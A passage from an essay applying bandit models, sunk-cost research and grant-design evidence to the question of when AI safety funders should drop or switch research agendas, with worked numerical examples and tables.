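If the switching cost becomes sixteen times larger, the critical value doubles, since 16^(1/4) = 2. Raising the critical value from 1 to 2 lowers the significance level from 32% to 4.6% and raises the largest possible Bayes factor for a result at the threshold from 1.6 to 7.4. Because of the fourth root, errors in estimating c have a much smaller effect on the critical value. An error by a factor of twelve, the difference between two months and two years of output, changes it by a factor of only 1.9.

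Cohen and colleagues also found that the test should be less strict when the data are noisier. If the noise in new observations is four times larger and the current standard error is the same, the critical value halves, for example from 2 to 1. Very noisy data will barely change the best estimate over the coming years, so today's gap will probably persist, at a continuing loss, and waiting will do little to show whether it is real. When the data are good, the person can expect to know much more soon, and switching now risks having to switch again.

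Clear feedback is rare in AI safety, so a funder that insists on the conventional 5% level may wait for evidence that never arrives. A funder can use a laxer test without taking noisy results at face value, because the model's best estimate is Bayesian and already gives a noisy result little weight. The test applies only to this discounted estimate.

The equivalence has limits that matter for a choice between agendas. It assumes that information arrives whatever the person does, as when other groups will settle the question, so it leaves out switching in order to learn. It also describes a position that can be adjusted by any amount, such as how much a programme emphasises theory, but there may be no intermediate options between two agendas. Finally, it is an approximation for small switching costs, and losing a year of output is not a small cost.

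### Evidence against the incumbent and evidence for the rival

Bad news about the incumbent and good news about the rival both bring a funder closer to moving, but they are not interchangeable. Bad news about the incumbent lowers the probability of soundness that the rival needs. Good news about the rival raises the probability that it has. In the running example, with β = 0.9 and a cost of 1 per move, the threshold falls as follows when the funder revises its estimate of the incumbent:

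| Incumbent's yearly yield | Chance the rival needs, learning only by moving | Chance the rival needs, if others will settle it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 85.7% |
| 0.3 | 26.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.1 | 20.0% | 71.4% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 52.6% |

If the funder learns that the incumbent yields 0.3 instead of 0.5, the odds that the rival is sound need to be only 0.37, rather than 0.6, to justify switching. Evidence for the rival with a Bayes factor of 1.6 would have brought the funder just as close to switching. Even if the incumbent proves worthless, a rival with a 5% chance of being sound isn't worth the cost of starting. If others are about to settle the question, the funder should wait for their answer unless the rival is more likely than not to be sound.

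An agenda's failures support a rival, as the rival's proponents often claim, only if those failures were more likely in a world where the rival is sound. Suppose both agendas assume that researchers can read a model's goals from its internal activity, and an experiment casts doubt on this. Both agendas become less attractive, and the funder may have less reason than before to switch from the incumbent to the rival. If the rival assumes the opposite, the same experiment both lowers the threshold for switching and raises the odds that the rival is sound.

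A lack of results can also count for or against an agenda. Lizzeri and colleagues distinguish settings where good news arrives faster from those where bad news does. An agenda whose success would be obvious, such as one seeking a proof, loses credibility with every quiet year. In the earlier example of a rival that could go years without a first result, each such year had a Bayes factor of 0.5. For an agenda that critics are trying to refute, a quiet year is evidence in its favor. If critics would refute an unsound agenda with probability one half each year, a quiet year doubles the odds that the agenda is sound. Three quiet years multiply those odds by eight, which exceeds the sixfold increase that the switching cost required.

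### When to drop the incumbent at once

Waiting has value only if the funder might learn something that would justify staying. The Gittins index already includes this possibility, so when the alternative has a known yield, the funder should leave at once if the incumbent's continuation index is below that yield minus c(1−β). If the alternative yields 0.5 and the switching cost c is 1, the cutoff is 0.4. If one year of work would show whether a speculative incumbent is sound, its index falls below this cutoff when its chance of being sound is under 6.25%.

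That figure is so low because a decisive answer is only a year away. If settling the question would take five years, the funder should leave below 21%. If an agenda has no prospect of a clear answer, the funder should compare its expected yield directly with the cutoff. Supporters who say an agenda needs more time should therefore be able to name a result that would end the uncertainty and say roughly when it will come.

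A decisive refutation is the simplest case. If a flaw means that the agenda will never yield anything, its index is zero, and further work is wasted even if the team is excellent and the cost of moving is high. The funder should leave for any known alternative worth more than the cost of starting it. If there is none, the funder should still stop and keep the money. The bandit model omits this option because the funder in it must back some agenda every year, but a foundation can usually save its budget until something better appears.

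The funder should also stop harmful work immediately, even if there is no rival agenda to fund. Research that mainly speeds up dangerous capabilities has a negative yield, so leaving the money unspent is better. The funder should continue only if the chance of better results later is large enough to make the index positive, or if stopping would do more damage than continuing.

In some models of research, it is best to stop while the project still looks profitable. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied a firm whose research may or may not succeed and whose potential invention fluctuates in value. As in Dixit's model, the firm should wait longer than a simple profit calculation suggests before it starts. But it may also do best to abandon the project early, while expected profit is still positive. This can happen when sunk costs are small, so that the firm can stop and restart cheaply.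 Patience is therefore not always the safer choice. A funder that can restart at little cost has much less reason to keep funding a project through a bad period than one whose team would break up permanently.

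## Telling justified persistence from the sunk-cost error

A funder that keeps backing a disappointing agenda may be following the best policy or making a mistake, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which. The Bellman equation includes the funder's beliefs, its current agenda, the switching cost and the discount factor, but not the money already spent. Two funders for which all of these inputs are the same should therefore make the same choice, even if one has spent $1 million on the agenda and the other $20 million. If the second is slower to leave only because it has spent more, it is making the sunk-cost error.

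Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, define the sunk-cost effect as a greater tendency to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it. Escalation of commitment is a broader term for persisting with a failing course of action for any reason, such as sunk costs or the wish to justify an earlier decision.

### What the experiments found

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a company that had spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish the plane. In another group, only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million to start developing such a plane despite the same competition.

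The two stories differ in more than past spending. In the first, $1 million buys a plane that cost $10 million to develop, and in the second it buys one that costs $1 million to develop. Arkes and Blumer also tried a version in which the new plane cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes, but the remaining cost was then ten times as high, so neither comparison holds both the remaining cost and the finished product fixed. The competitor's plane was so clearly better that past spending probably explains much of the gap, though perhaps not all.

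When other students read the same stories and estimated the plane's chance of financial success, those whose story said the money had already been spent gave an average of 41%, against 34% for the others. This matters more to a funder than the first result because the bias can enter through p. If a funder puts an inflated p into the formulas, the result can favor staying even though past spending is not an input.

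In their best-known experiment, Arkes and Blumer gave randomly chosen buyers of $15 season tickets at a university theatre a discount of $2 or $7. Those who paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets for the first five plays, while those with a discount used 3.3. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The sample was only 54 people.

In Barry Staw's 1976 study of escalation, business students who felt responsible for an earlier decision that had lost money put more into the same option than students whose earlier decision had gone well. Attempts to replicate this have had limited success. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one failure and one mixed result, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

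Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 estimates from earlier research. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. For decisions about whether to continue a project it was 0.44, which would make the average person with a sunk cost keener to continue than about 67% of people without one. Results varied widely between studies. In project decisions the effect was larger when more time had passed since the first investment, and familiarity with economics made no significant difference. Most of the studies gave students hypothetical scenarios, so they provide little evidence about professional funders.

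Recent experiments with real stakes have found weaker sunk-cost effects. In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) charged 1,806 people a random price of $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a paid counting task. Participants knew the possible prices before they bought, so a high price could not suggest a better product, as it might have done at the theatre. Those who paid $2 more stayed at the task about 1.1 minutes longer, compared with an average of 14 minutes. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations and borderline statistically significant. In a second experiment, making YouTube users wait longer to skip an advertisement had no overall effect on how long they watched the video.

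Both of those experiments concern the use of something already paid for. In a study closer to a funder's problem, *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) asked participants whether to put more money into a project they had started, and found no standard sunk-cost bias. But Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) found that people who had put more mental effort into a task were more likely to continue when continuing was itself demanding.

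The sunk-cost effect probably exists, but it may be much smaller than the older studies suggest. It seems too weak to explain on its own why an organisation would keep a failed agenda for years. Gwern argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that the convincing examples come from organisations and probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition.

### How people switch when switching costs money

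Other experiments compare people's choices directly with an optimal policy. Magnani, Gorry and Oprea (2016), in *Time and State Dependence in an Ss Decision Experiment*, showed participants a quantity that drifted at random. They earned less the further it was from its best level, and could pay a fixed cost to bring it back. As in Cohen and colleagues' model, the loss grows with the square of the gap, so the best policy is to do nothing while the quantity is inside a band and adjust it when it reaches the edge.

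On average, participants adjusted very close to the optimal edge. But they did not keep to a fixed band, and their decisions seem to have depended on time as well as on the size of the gap. A funder does something similar when it reconsiders its agenda because five years have passed, whatever the evidence.

Roth and colleagues describe a 2007 computer game that more closely resembles a bandit problem. Players paid to sail to an island, dug for treasure there and decided when to move on. Most correctly ignored the cost of the voyage.

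People can handle switching costs fairly well when they can see the costs and payoffs on a screen. A funder has to estimate both, often with help from the people whose work is in question, and the sunk-cost error is more likely to arise in those estimates.

Experience with the incumbent can distort these estimates even if nobody cares about sunk costs. *From Arms to Trees* (Levinthal, 2021) describes the "competence trap", in which an organisation becomes so skilled at an inferior activity that a better one looks worse when first tried. A funder falls into this trap if it compares an experienced team's output with a new team's first year. The new team's slow start is part of the switching cost and is weak evidence about whether the rival agenda is sound.

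### When past spending is a good reason to stay

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that reacting to past spending is rational in many situations, because the spending carries information, people care about their reputations, and money and time are limited. The bandit models can include all of these reasons.

Past work can favor continuing an agenda by bringing an answer closer. Suppose an agenda has a 0.3 chance of being sound and takes five years of work to test. With β = 0.9, its index is 0.511 at the start. After four years of work that leave the probability unchanged, one year remains and the index is 0.811. A funder whose alternative yields 0.7 a year should not have started this agenda but should now finish testing it. Past work can also count against an agenda, as fruitless years did for the rival that could produce its first result in any year. In both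 cases, the choice depends on what the work achieved or revealed rather than on what it cost.

A funder known for dropping grantees may have to offer more to attract researchers to its next agenda. This is a future cost of leaving, so it belongs in c. The funder should check that leaving would really damage its reputation, since continuing to pay for an obvious failure may damage it more.

Past spending also leaves a funder with less money. If that shortens the time the funder expects to keep funding research, the funder has less time to recoup a switching cost and should be slower to switch agendas than one with the same beliefs and more money.

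McAfee and colleagues are therefore right that a link between past spending and persistence does not prove an error. But past spending matters here only through the funder's beliefs, c or β. A funder that has already estimated those and then gives extra weight to the amount spent counts that spending twice.

*Mnemonomics* (2011) offers a different explanation, in which people with imperfect memories use past spending as a reminder of how promising a project looked when they began. This is a reason for funders to write down why they chose an agenda, so that they don't need to infer it later from how much they spent.

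### Weak drugs that stay in trials

Drug development provides evidence from real organisations because clinical trials eventually show whether a company was right to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, and compared mature firms with early-stage firms that had not yet successfully developed a drug.

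Early-stage firms were more likely to move a candidate from Phase I trials to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and their candidates were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of single-product firms are reluctant to give up their only viable candidate, at their shareholders' expense.

Worse results alone would not show that a firm is making the sunk-cost error. Suppose a trial costs 1 and a successful drug is worth 10. A firm with one candidate should run the trial if the chance of success is above 10%. A firm that can run only one trial, and has another candidate with a 30% chance, should drop anything below 30%. The first firm's trials will fail more often even if both firms decide perfectly. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, makes the related point that firms choose which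 compounds to advance for commercial as well as technical reasons.

The firms' finances provide stronger evidence of a mistake. The pattern was more pronounced in early-stage firms with large cash reserves, which could pay for another trial without first persuading outside investors. Part of this difference could also have an innocent explanation, since firms short of cash may have had to drop candidates that were worth testing. Still, a cash-rich firm can always return money to its shareholders instead of running a poor trial.

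An AI safety organisation built around one agenda is in much the same position as the single-product firm. Its staff may have nothing else to work on, but its funder has other options. The funder should therefore compare the agenda with everything else the money could support, and be somewhat cautious about the organisation's view on whether to continue.

### When the goal moves

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that organisations reliably abandon projects when they planned to. A real option is an investment that gives the investor the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. Backing a speculative agenda for a trial year is one example. Much of its value comes from the possibility of stopping, so an organisation that stops late will have overvalued it from the start.

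If the funder always leaves two years late, the index of the rival with a 0.3 chance of being sound falls from 0.811 to 0.613, as it did under a three-year grant commitment. If the funder never leaves, the index falls to 0.3.

Adner and Levinthal argue that exits come late because nobody can prove a project has failed. A missed target shows only that a team did not reach it with the time and money it had. More time might help, or the technology might suit a different purpose, possibly one nobody had thought of at the start. The people running a project also have more to lose than executives who oversee a whole portfolio, and tend to see more promise in it. At one technology firm, managers had a "death row" of projects that they had formally agreed to end but that kept getting reprieves.

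A firm can prevent this by fixing the goals and deadlines at the start. Adner and Levinthal accept that a firm with rigid criteria may discard useful discoveries it made while failing at something else.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, object that this gives up too much. They argue that an organisation sets its criteria when it knows least, and that what it learns later can be a good reason to change them. A firm can also shrink or redirect a project instead of stopping it. They attribute late exits to poor management and list other remedies, such as having different people start projects and evaluate them.

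Another reply, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that escalation is likely mainly outside unregulated for-profit organisations. Many AI safety funders are charities, so this argument would not exempt them. The firms Guedj and Scharfstein studied were for-profit and had public shareholders, although drug development is heavily regulated.

In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) say that the replies treat a strategic tradeoff as a mere problem of implementation. Efficient stopping and open-ended discovery conflict, so an organisation has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

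A funder can respect both sides' points by treating a redefined agenda as a new one. The team may propose any goal it likes, but the new version has to compete with the other agendas on its own evidence, and the old version keeps its record of failure. The switching cost will often be low because the team and its tools are already in place, which is a legitimate advantage.

### Testing one agenda

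Suppose an organisation has spent six years and $12 million on detecting deception in AI models from their internal activity. An alternative agenda is certain to yield 0.5 a year, and the discount factor β is 0.9. The team says its own agenda has a 30% chance of being sound, one more year of work will show whether it is, and switching would lose a year's output. As in the earlier examples, a sound agenda yields 1 a year even before anyone knows it is sound.

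Leaving now is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Staying for a year, and leaving then if the agenda fails, is worth

0.3 + 0.9[0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4] = 5.52.

On the team's figures, the organisation should stay. All the figures are invented, but the same questions apply to a real case.

**Does the case for staying rest on future costs or past ones?** The $12 million is a past cost, so it should not appear anywhere in the calculation. Past costs can also be included in c by mistake. Suppose 0.4 of the team's estimate is the value of software it built for this agenda, and the alternative needs nothing like it. The value of staying already includes anything the software will contribute, so it should not be counted again in c, which falls to 0.6. Leaving is then worth 4.40 and staying 5.77, so this correction alone doesn't change the decision.

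**Has the definition of success moved?** Two years ago, the team promised to catch 90% of deceptive answers from a model it had not trained on. It missed that target last year and again this year, and now describes success as giving other researchers useful leads. Its 30% estimate that the agenda is sound dates from before the two failures. If a sound agenda had a 50% chance of meeting the target each year, and an unsound one had no chance, each failure halves the odds that the agenda is sound. Two failures lower them from 3/7 to 3/28, a probability of 9.7%.

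Staying is now worth 4.54, barely more than leaving, but only if next year brings a decisive answer. The team has said "one more year" before, and if the answer takes three years, staying is worth 3.86 and the organisation should leave.

The new goal is worth considering as a separate proposal. If adapting the existing work to it would cost 0.1, it would have to yield more than 0.45 a year to beat leaving. Evidence for that yield should come from researchers who have used the team's leads. Because past investment inflated the students' estimates, someone who neither chose the agenda nor works on it should make the assessment.

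**Would an outsider pay the entry cost to start this agenda today?** Imagine a newcomer with the same beliefs and no agenda of its own, which would have to pay c to start either one. Its answer depends on which version of the case it accepts:

| Version of the case | Value of staying | Value of leaving now | Would a newcomer start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own figures | 5.52 | 4.00 | yes |
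| Past costs removed from c | 5.77 | 4.40 | yes |
| Two missed targets counted as well | 4.54 | 4.40 | no |
| Answer takes three years instead of one | 3.86 | 4.40 | no |

If a newcomer would start the agenda, the organisation should stay. If a newcomer would not, staying may still be right, as the third row shows. Starting this agenda would be worth only 4.54 − 0.6 = 3.94 to a newcomer, less than the 4.40 it could get from the alternative. The organisation has already paid to start, and would have to pay 0.6 to leave. It would therefore switch too often if it left whenever it would not start the agenda today. When a newcomer would not start the agenda, staying is better by less than the switching cost, if it is better at all, so the organisation should check its estimates carefully. In the third row, staying is better by only 0.14, and this advantage disappears if the agenda's chance of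 being sound falls from 9.7% to about 7.3%.

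## Setting review dates and exit terms

The organisation in the last example had to judge its agenda after two missed targets, while the team was asking for another year. The decision would have been easier if the organisation had agreed at the start when to review the agenda and what result would end it.

Most theory about how often to reconsider measures a policy by its regret, which is how much less total reward it earns than always playing the best single arm would. Any policy that has to learn which arm is best will have some regret, so the important measure is how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows in proportion to T, the policy loses as much per round at the end as at the start, so it has learned nothing useful.

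### Lengthening blocks

When each arm has a fixed average reward and switching is free, the lowest achievable regret grows very slowly, like the logarithm of T. Agrawal, Hedge and Teneketzis (1988), in *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation rules for the multiarmed bandit problem*, showed that a switching cost does not change this growth rate in the long run. Their policy groups plays of the same arm into blocks of increasing length.

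Suppose a chooser's visits to the weaker arm last one round, then two, then three, and so on. Ten rounds on that arm take four visits, and 1,000 rounds take 45. Each visit needs a switch there and a switch back, so the number of switches per round on the weaker arm falls from 0.8 to 0.09. As the visits get longer, the share of the regret that comes from switching costs approaches zero.

Boone and Maillard (2025) reach the same conclusion from a much more general result in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*. In a Markov decision process, each choice can change the situation the chooser faces next. The process is communicating if the chooser can get from any situation to any other. A bandit with switching costs fits this description because the arm in use is part of the situation. When Boone and Maillard apply their bound to it, the switching cost does not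 appear in the result.

### When conditions keep changing

An agenda's average yield may change over time. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) let an adversary set every arm's results in advance, in any pattern. The best achievable regret over T rounds grows as √T when switching is free and, ignoring logarithmic factors, as T^(2/3) when there is a switching cost. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many rounds with a switching cost, compared with 100 times as many without one.

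In the adversary's hardest pattern, all the arms rise and fall together, and one is always slightly better than the rest. A chooser who stays on one arm sees its results change but can't tell whether it is the best one. Something similar could happen in AI safety if better AI tools raise the output of every agenda. A funder would see the incumbent agenda produce more each year but learn little about whether the rival would have produced even more.

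The usual policy for this setting plays one arm throughout each block and reconsiders only between blocks. The best block length, B, balances two losses. With K arms and a switching cost of c:

1. There are T/B blocks, so switching costs at most cT/B.
2. Each block acts as one round with stakes B times as high, so the regret from choosing badly is about B√(KT/B), or √(KTB).
3. The two losses are equal when B = c^(2/3) × (T/K)^(1/3).

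*Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs*, by Amir, Azov and colleagues, uses this block length. The block length implies that a funder with a switching cost of two years' output should wait about five times as long between reviews as one with a switching cost of two months' output. Doubling the horizon lengthens the wait by only 26%.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that playing one arm throughout each block has slightly higher regret than the best policy, by a factor of about (log T)^(2/3). Gan's policy makes up to four switches at random times within a block and gives most weight to results just before and just after a switch, when conditions have had little time to change. A funder could compare agendas the same way, but a new team's slow start would distort the comparison.

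Switching adds so much regret in these problems because it is the only way to learn about the other arms. If the chooser can see every arm's results, regret grows as √T even with a switching cost. In *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) worked out how much the chooser needs to see. Their simplest case, apple tasting, has two actions, one that reveals the value of both and one that reveals nothing. For example, a funder might be choosing between a method for training honest AI models and a method for detecting dishonest ones, where only the detection team could find out whether the training method works.

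Regret in apple tasting still grows only as √T. The chooser stays on the uninformative action and starts a trial of the informative one at random, about once every √T rounds. It continues the trial as long as the informative action is ahead on total reward since the trial began. A trial that ends therefore loses at most one round's reward plus the cost of two switches.

With more than two actions, the √T rate requires that in every pair, one action reveals the value of both. A third action that reveals both is not enough, because the chooser would have to switch away from both to use it. A separate evaluation programme is therefore less useful if the funder has to stop backing both agendas to pay for it.

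### When the number of moves is limited

A funder may be able to change agenda only a few times before its staff or grantees lose patience. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Phase Transitions and Cyclic Phenomena in Bandits with Switching Constraints*, studied a chooser with k arms of fixed average reward and at most S switches. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest worst-case regret grows as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(−m))), where m is (S − 1)/(k − 1) rounded down, or 0 if S is 0.

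| Switches allowed | Regret with two agendas | Regret with three agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | T | T |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | T |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | T^(2/3) |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | T^(2/3) |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | T^(4/7) |
| 6 | T^(32/63) | T^(4/7) |

With two agendas, a single switch lets the funder try both but not return to the first if it preferred that one. With three, the funder needs two switches to try them all and a third to go back to the best. A fourth switch doesn't improve the rate at which regret grows, because comparing all three again takes two more switches after the third. Being able to return is essential because, in the worst case, a policy that can never go back to an agenda it left has regret proportional to T.

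Limiting the number of moves also limits the value of frequent reviews. With two agendas and three moves, two review dates set in advance give the same worst-case growth rate as constant monitoring. Simchi-Levi and Xu's formula puts review number i at round

k^(1−a) × T^a, where a = (2 − 2^(1−i))/(2 − 2^(−m)).

Suppose a funder is choosing between two agendas over ten years, with time counted in months. If it is allowed two moves, it would hold one review, in month 31. With three moves it would hold reviews in months 21 and 67, and with four in months 18, 53 and 91. Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that these results concern the worst case and that policies that respond to the data more often may do better in practice.

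### A horizon of ten years

The long-run results give little reassurance to a funder that can make only two or three moves. Switching costs become negligible when they are spread over many rounds. If three moves each lose a year of a fully successful agenda's output, the funder loses 3% of the most it could produce in a century, but 30% of the most it could produce in a decade.

The formulas are also unreliable over short periods. Take two agendas whose yearly projects succeed 60% and 50% of the time. Boone and Maillard's bound implies that over T years, a good policy spends about 49 × ln T years on the weaker one, which would be 113 years for T = 10.

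The guarantees for changing conditions are no more useful. Amir and colleagues prove that with fixed blocks, regret including switching costs is at most 11 × (cK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). A funder that picked an agenda at random and never switched would have a regret of at most T. With two agendas and a switching cost of one year's output, the guarantee improves on that only after 2,662 years. The policy may perform far better than this, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

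Over ten years, the test used at the review dates above can never drop an agenda early. Simchi-Levi and Xu's policy does so only if the agenda's confidence interval lies wholly below another's. With monthly results scored from 0 to 1, two averages can differ by at most 1, but the test requires a difference of 1.9 in month 21 and 1.07 in month 67. The funder would therefore try each agenda twice and then back the one with the higher average.

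A funder with few moves should instead take its review date from a plan worked out in advance. In the earlier example of a rival that could produce its first result in any year, the best plan was to return to the incumbent after four years without a result. Nothing that could happen before then would change the decision, so a single review after four years works as well as annual reviews and takes less preparation.

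The exact review date matters much less than having one. In that example, returning after three fruitless years instead of four loses about 0.11 years of a fully successful agenda's output, and waiting for a fifth loses about 0.09. A funder that never reviewed the rival would lose almost 2.5 years of that output, measured from the fourth year. Even with a date set, a funder should bring the review forward if something happens that the plan didn't account for, such as a refutation of the agenda's main premise.

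### Pilots, notice periods and milestones

Grant terms determine whether a funder can act on what a review finds. For the rival with a 0.3 chance of being sound that one year of work settles, the terms change the index as follows (with β = 0.9 and no other cost of moving):

| Terms offered to the rival's team | Rival's index |
|---|---|
| One year, then the funder may stop at once | 0.811 |
| One year, then six months' wind-down if it fails | 0.747 |
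| One year, then a year's wind-down if it fails | 0.693 |
| Three years guaranteed | 0.613 |

A wind-down grant pays a team for a fixed period after the funder decides to stop. It gives researchers some security and costs less than a long guarantee. In the table, the team's work during that period has no value, which is too pessimistic. Staff can finish papers, document their code and look for other work, which lowers both the re-entry cost and the harm to grantees. A funder that promises a wind-down grant should therefore use a smaller c for the rest of the calculation.

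Transition money sometimes arrives only after funders have begun to leave. In September 2026 the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $165 million fund to help poorer countries decide which donor-funded health programmes to keep. Total aid had already fallen by more than 20% in 2025. Research grants are much smaller, and funders and researchers can easily agree at the start on a few months' notice before funding ends.

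Pilots keep the first commitment small. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first grants from the institute's £27 million programme. If those 60 projects used all the money, they would average £450,000 each. In global health, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) separates early funding of $200,000 to $10 million, for up to two years, from grants of $10 million to more than $50 million, for up to three years. However, a pilot is a poor test of an agenda that works only at scale, because the pilot would probably fail even if the agenda were sound.

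Larger grants can come in tranches, with each payment depending on a milestone. How hard the milestone should be depends on its purpose, as these invented figures show:

| Milestone | Chance a sound agenda meets it | Chance an unsound one does | Bayes factor if met | Bayes factor if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Medium | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Hard | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |

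Suppose an agenda has an even chance of being sound. Missing the easy milestone lowers that probability to 11%, while missing the hard one lowers it only to 38%. Meeting the easy milestone raises it to 61%, and meeting the hard one raises it to 95%. A funder that uses one ambitious target to decide both exit and expansion will therefore abandon good agendas. The exit condition should instead be a milestone that a sound agenda would almost certainly meet, and the expansion condition should be one that an unsound agenda would almost never meet.

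The deception-detection team's yearly target had this problem. A sound agenda had only a 50% chance of meeting it, so a miss was weak evidence that the agenda was unsound. Missing an easier target, such as beating a simple existing method on a model the team had not trained on, would have been a better exit condition.

A funder should write the exit condition before the work starts, using a threshold that reflects the switching cost. It should also set a review date, name someone outside the team to judge the result and state how long the wind-down will last. The funder can also specify that a new goal counts as a new proposal.

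### The Resolution grant

Conditions of a different kind apply to a large recent grant to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In July, Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. The two organisations went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks.

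About a third of the money is conditional, but the published conditions concern Resolution's capacity to spend it. Resolution could hire well and need more computing power even if its research was failing, so Coefficient Giving could not use these conditions to decide when to abandon an unsound agenda. The conditions do protect the funder from paying for growth that doesn't happen, which is a real risk because Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

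There is a good reason not to tie this money to particular results. Resolution describes its work as a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, all of which could fail. If one fails, the researchers working on it may be able to move to another without leaving the organisation, which should be cheaper than closing one group and starting another. A condition tied to one bet could discourage them from moving.

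Resolution also counts evidence that alignment is hard as a useful outcome. That makes failure harder to define, since an obstacle could be either a valuable discovery or a sign that the approach was wrong. A test based on results may come later. Resolution initially sought $100–150 million and planned to raise at least ten times more if it could show it was successfully exploring many lines of research in parallel. The next funding round is a natural place for a firm milestone, which Coefficient Giving could write well in advance.

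### The case for long commitment

In the bandit models, reviewing an agenda doesn't affect the work itself. But researchers who know a review is coming may choose safer projects. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso modelled an employer whose worker can use a familiar method or explore a new one. He found that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates, or even rewards, early failure and pays for later success.

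Suppose a familiar method succeeds in 60% of years. A new one has a 50% chance of succeeding in its first year and, if it does, a 90% chance in the second. If it fails, the researcher can go back to the familiar method. Over two years, trying the new method first yields 1.25 expected successes, compared with 1.20 for the familiar method alone. But if the funder renews the grant only after a successful first year, trying the new method first lowers the chance of renewal from 60% to 50%, which discourages the better plan. If renewal depends on the second year instead, it raises the chance from 60% to 75%.

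The best-known evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso. They compared 73 biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on NIH grants. The institute supported its investigators for five years, made the first review lenient and allowed a two-year phase-down if it did not renew their funding. NIH grants paid for specified projects and had shorter review cycles.

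After adjusting for differences between the groups, the study estimated that Hughes funding led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the 1% most cited. The Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they took greater risks, and changes in their papers' topics suggest that they also explored more.

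The institute did not choose its investigators at random, and it may have spotted potential that the study's adjustments did not account for. It also gave them generous budgets, expert feedback and a prestigious title, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference came from the longer commitment. All the scientists already had excellent records, so a similar commitment to an average team might achieve less.

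The Hughes programme also funded people rather than projects, so its investigators could drop a line of research whenever they liked without losing their funding. The study is therefore evidence for giving good researchers security, but it provides little evidence for keeping them on a particular agenda. An AI safety funder could promise a team several years of salary and still review its agenda on the dates in the plan.

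This promise lowers the rival's index less if the researchers can do other useful work during the phase-down. With a two-year phase-down after a failed one-year trial, the index is 0.613 if the researchers produce nothing in those two years, and 0.698 if they move to other work and produce half as much as the funder's alternative would have.

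## Divided budgets and several funders

The basic bandit model assumes a single funder that pays for one agenda at a time. It leaves out other funders in the field, and it doesn't allow a funder to promise one team several years of salary while trying out another agenda. A funder that can divide its budget needs much weaker evidence before it tries a rival agenda, but if it can learn from other funders, it has a reason to let them try the rival first.

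### Testing a rival with part of the budget

In the earlier example, the incumbent yields 0.5 a year, β = 0.9, every move costs 1, and one year of work settles whether the rival is sound. A funder that had to move its whole budget needed at least a 37.5% chance that the rival was sound to justify the move.

Suppose a tenth of the budget is enough to settle the question in the same year, and the cost of a move is proportional to the amount moved. If the rival is unsound, the funder loses 0.24 instead of 2.4. If it is sound, the tenth that moved early gains 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the rest, which moves a year later, gains 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. The odds that the rival is sound therefore need to exceed only 0.24/3.64, or 0.066, which is a probability of 6.2%.

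This works only if a small team learns almost as fast as a large one. In the model of Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps (2005), the chance of a breakthrough is proportional to effort, and the best plan for a team is to put all its effort into the risky option while the probability that the option is good is above a threshold, and none once it is below.

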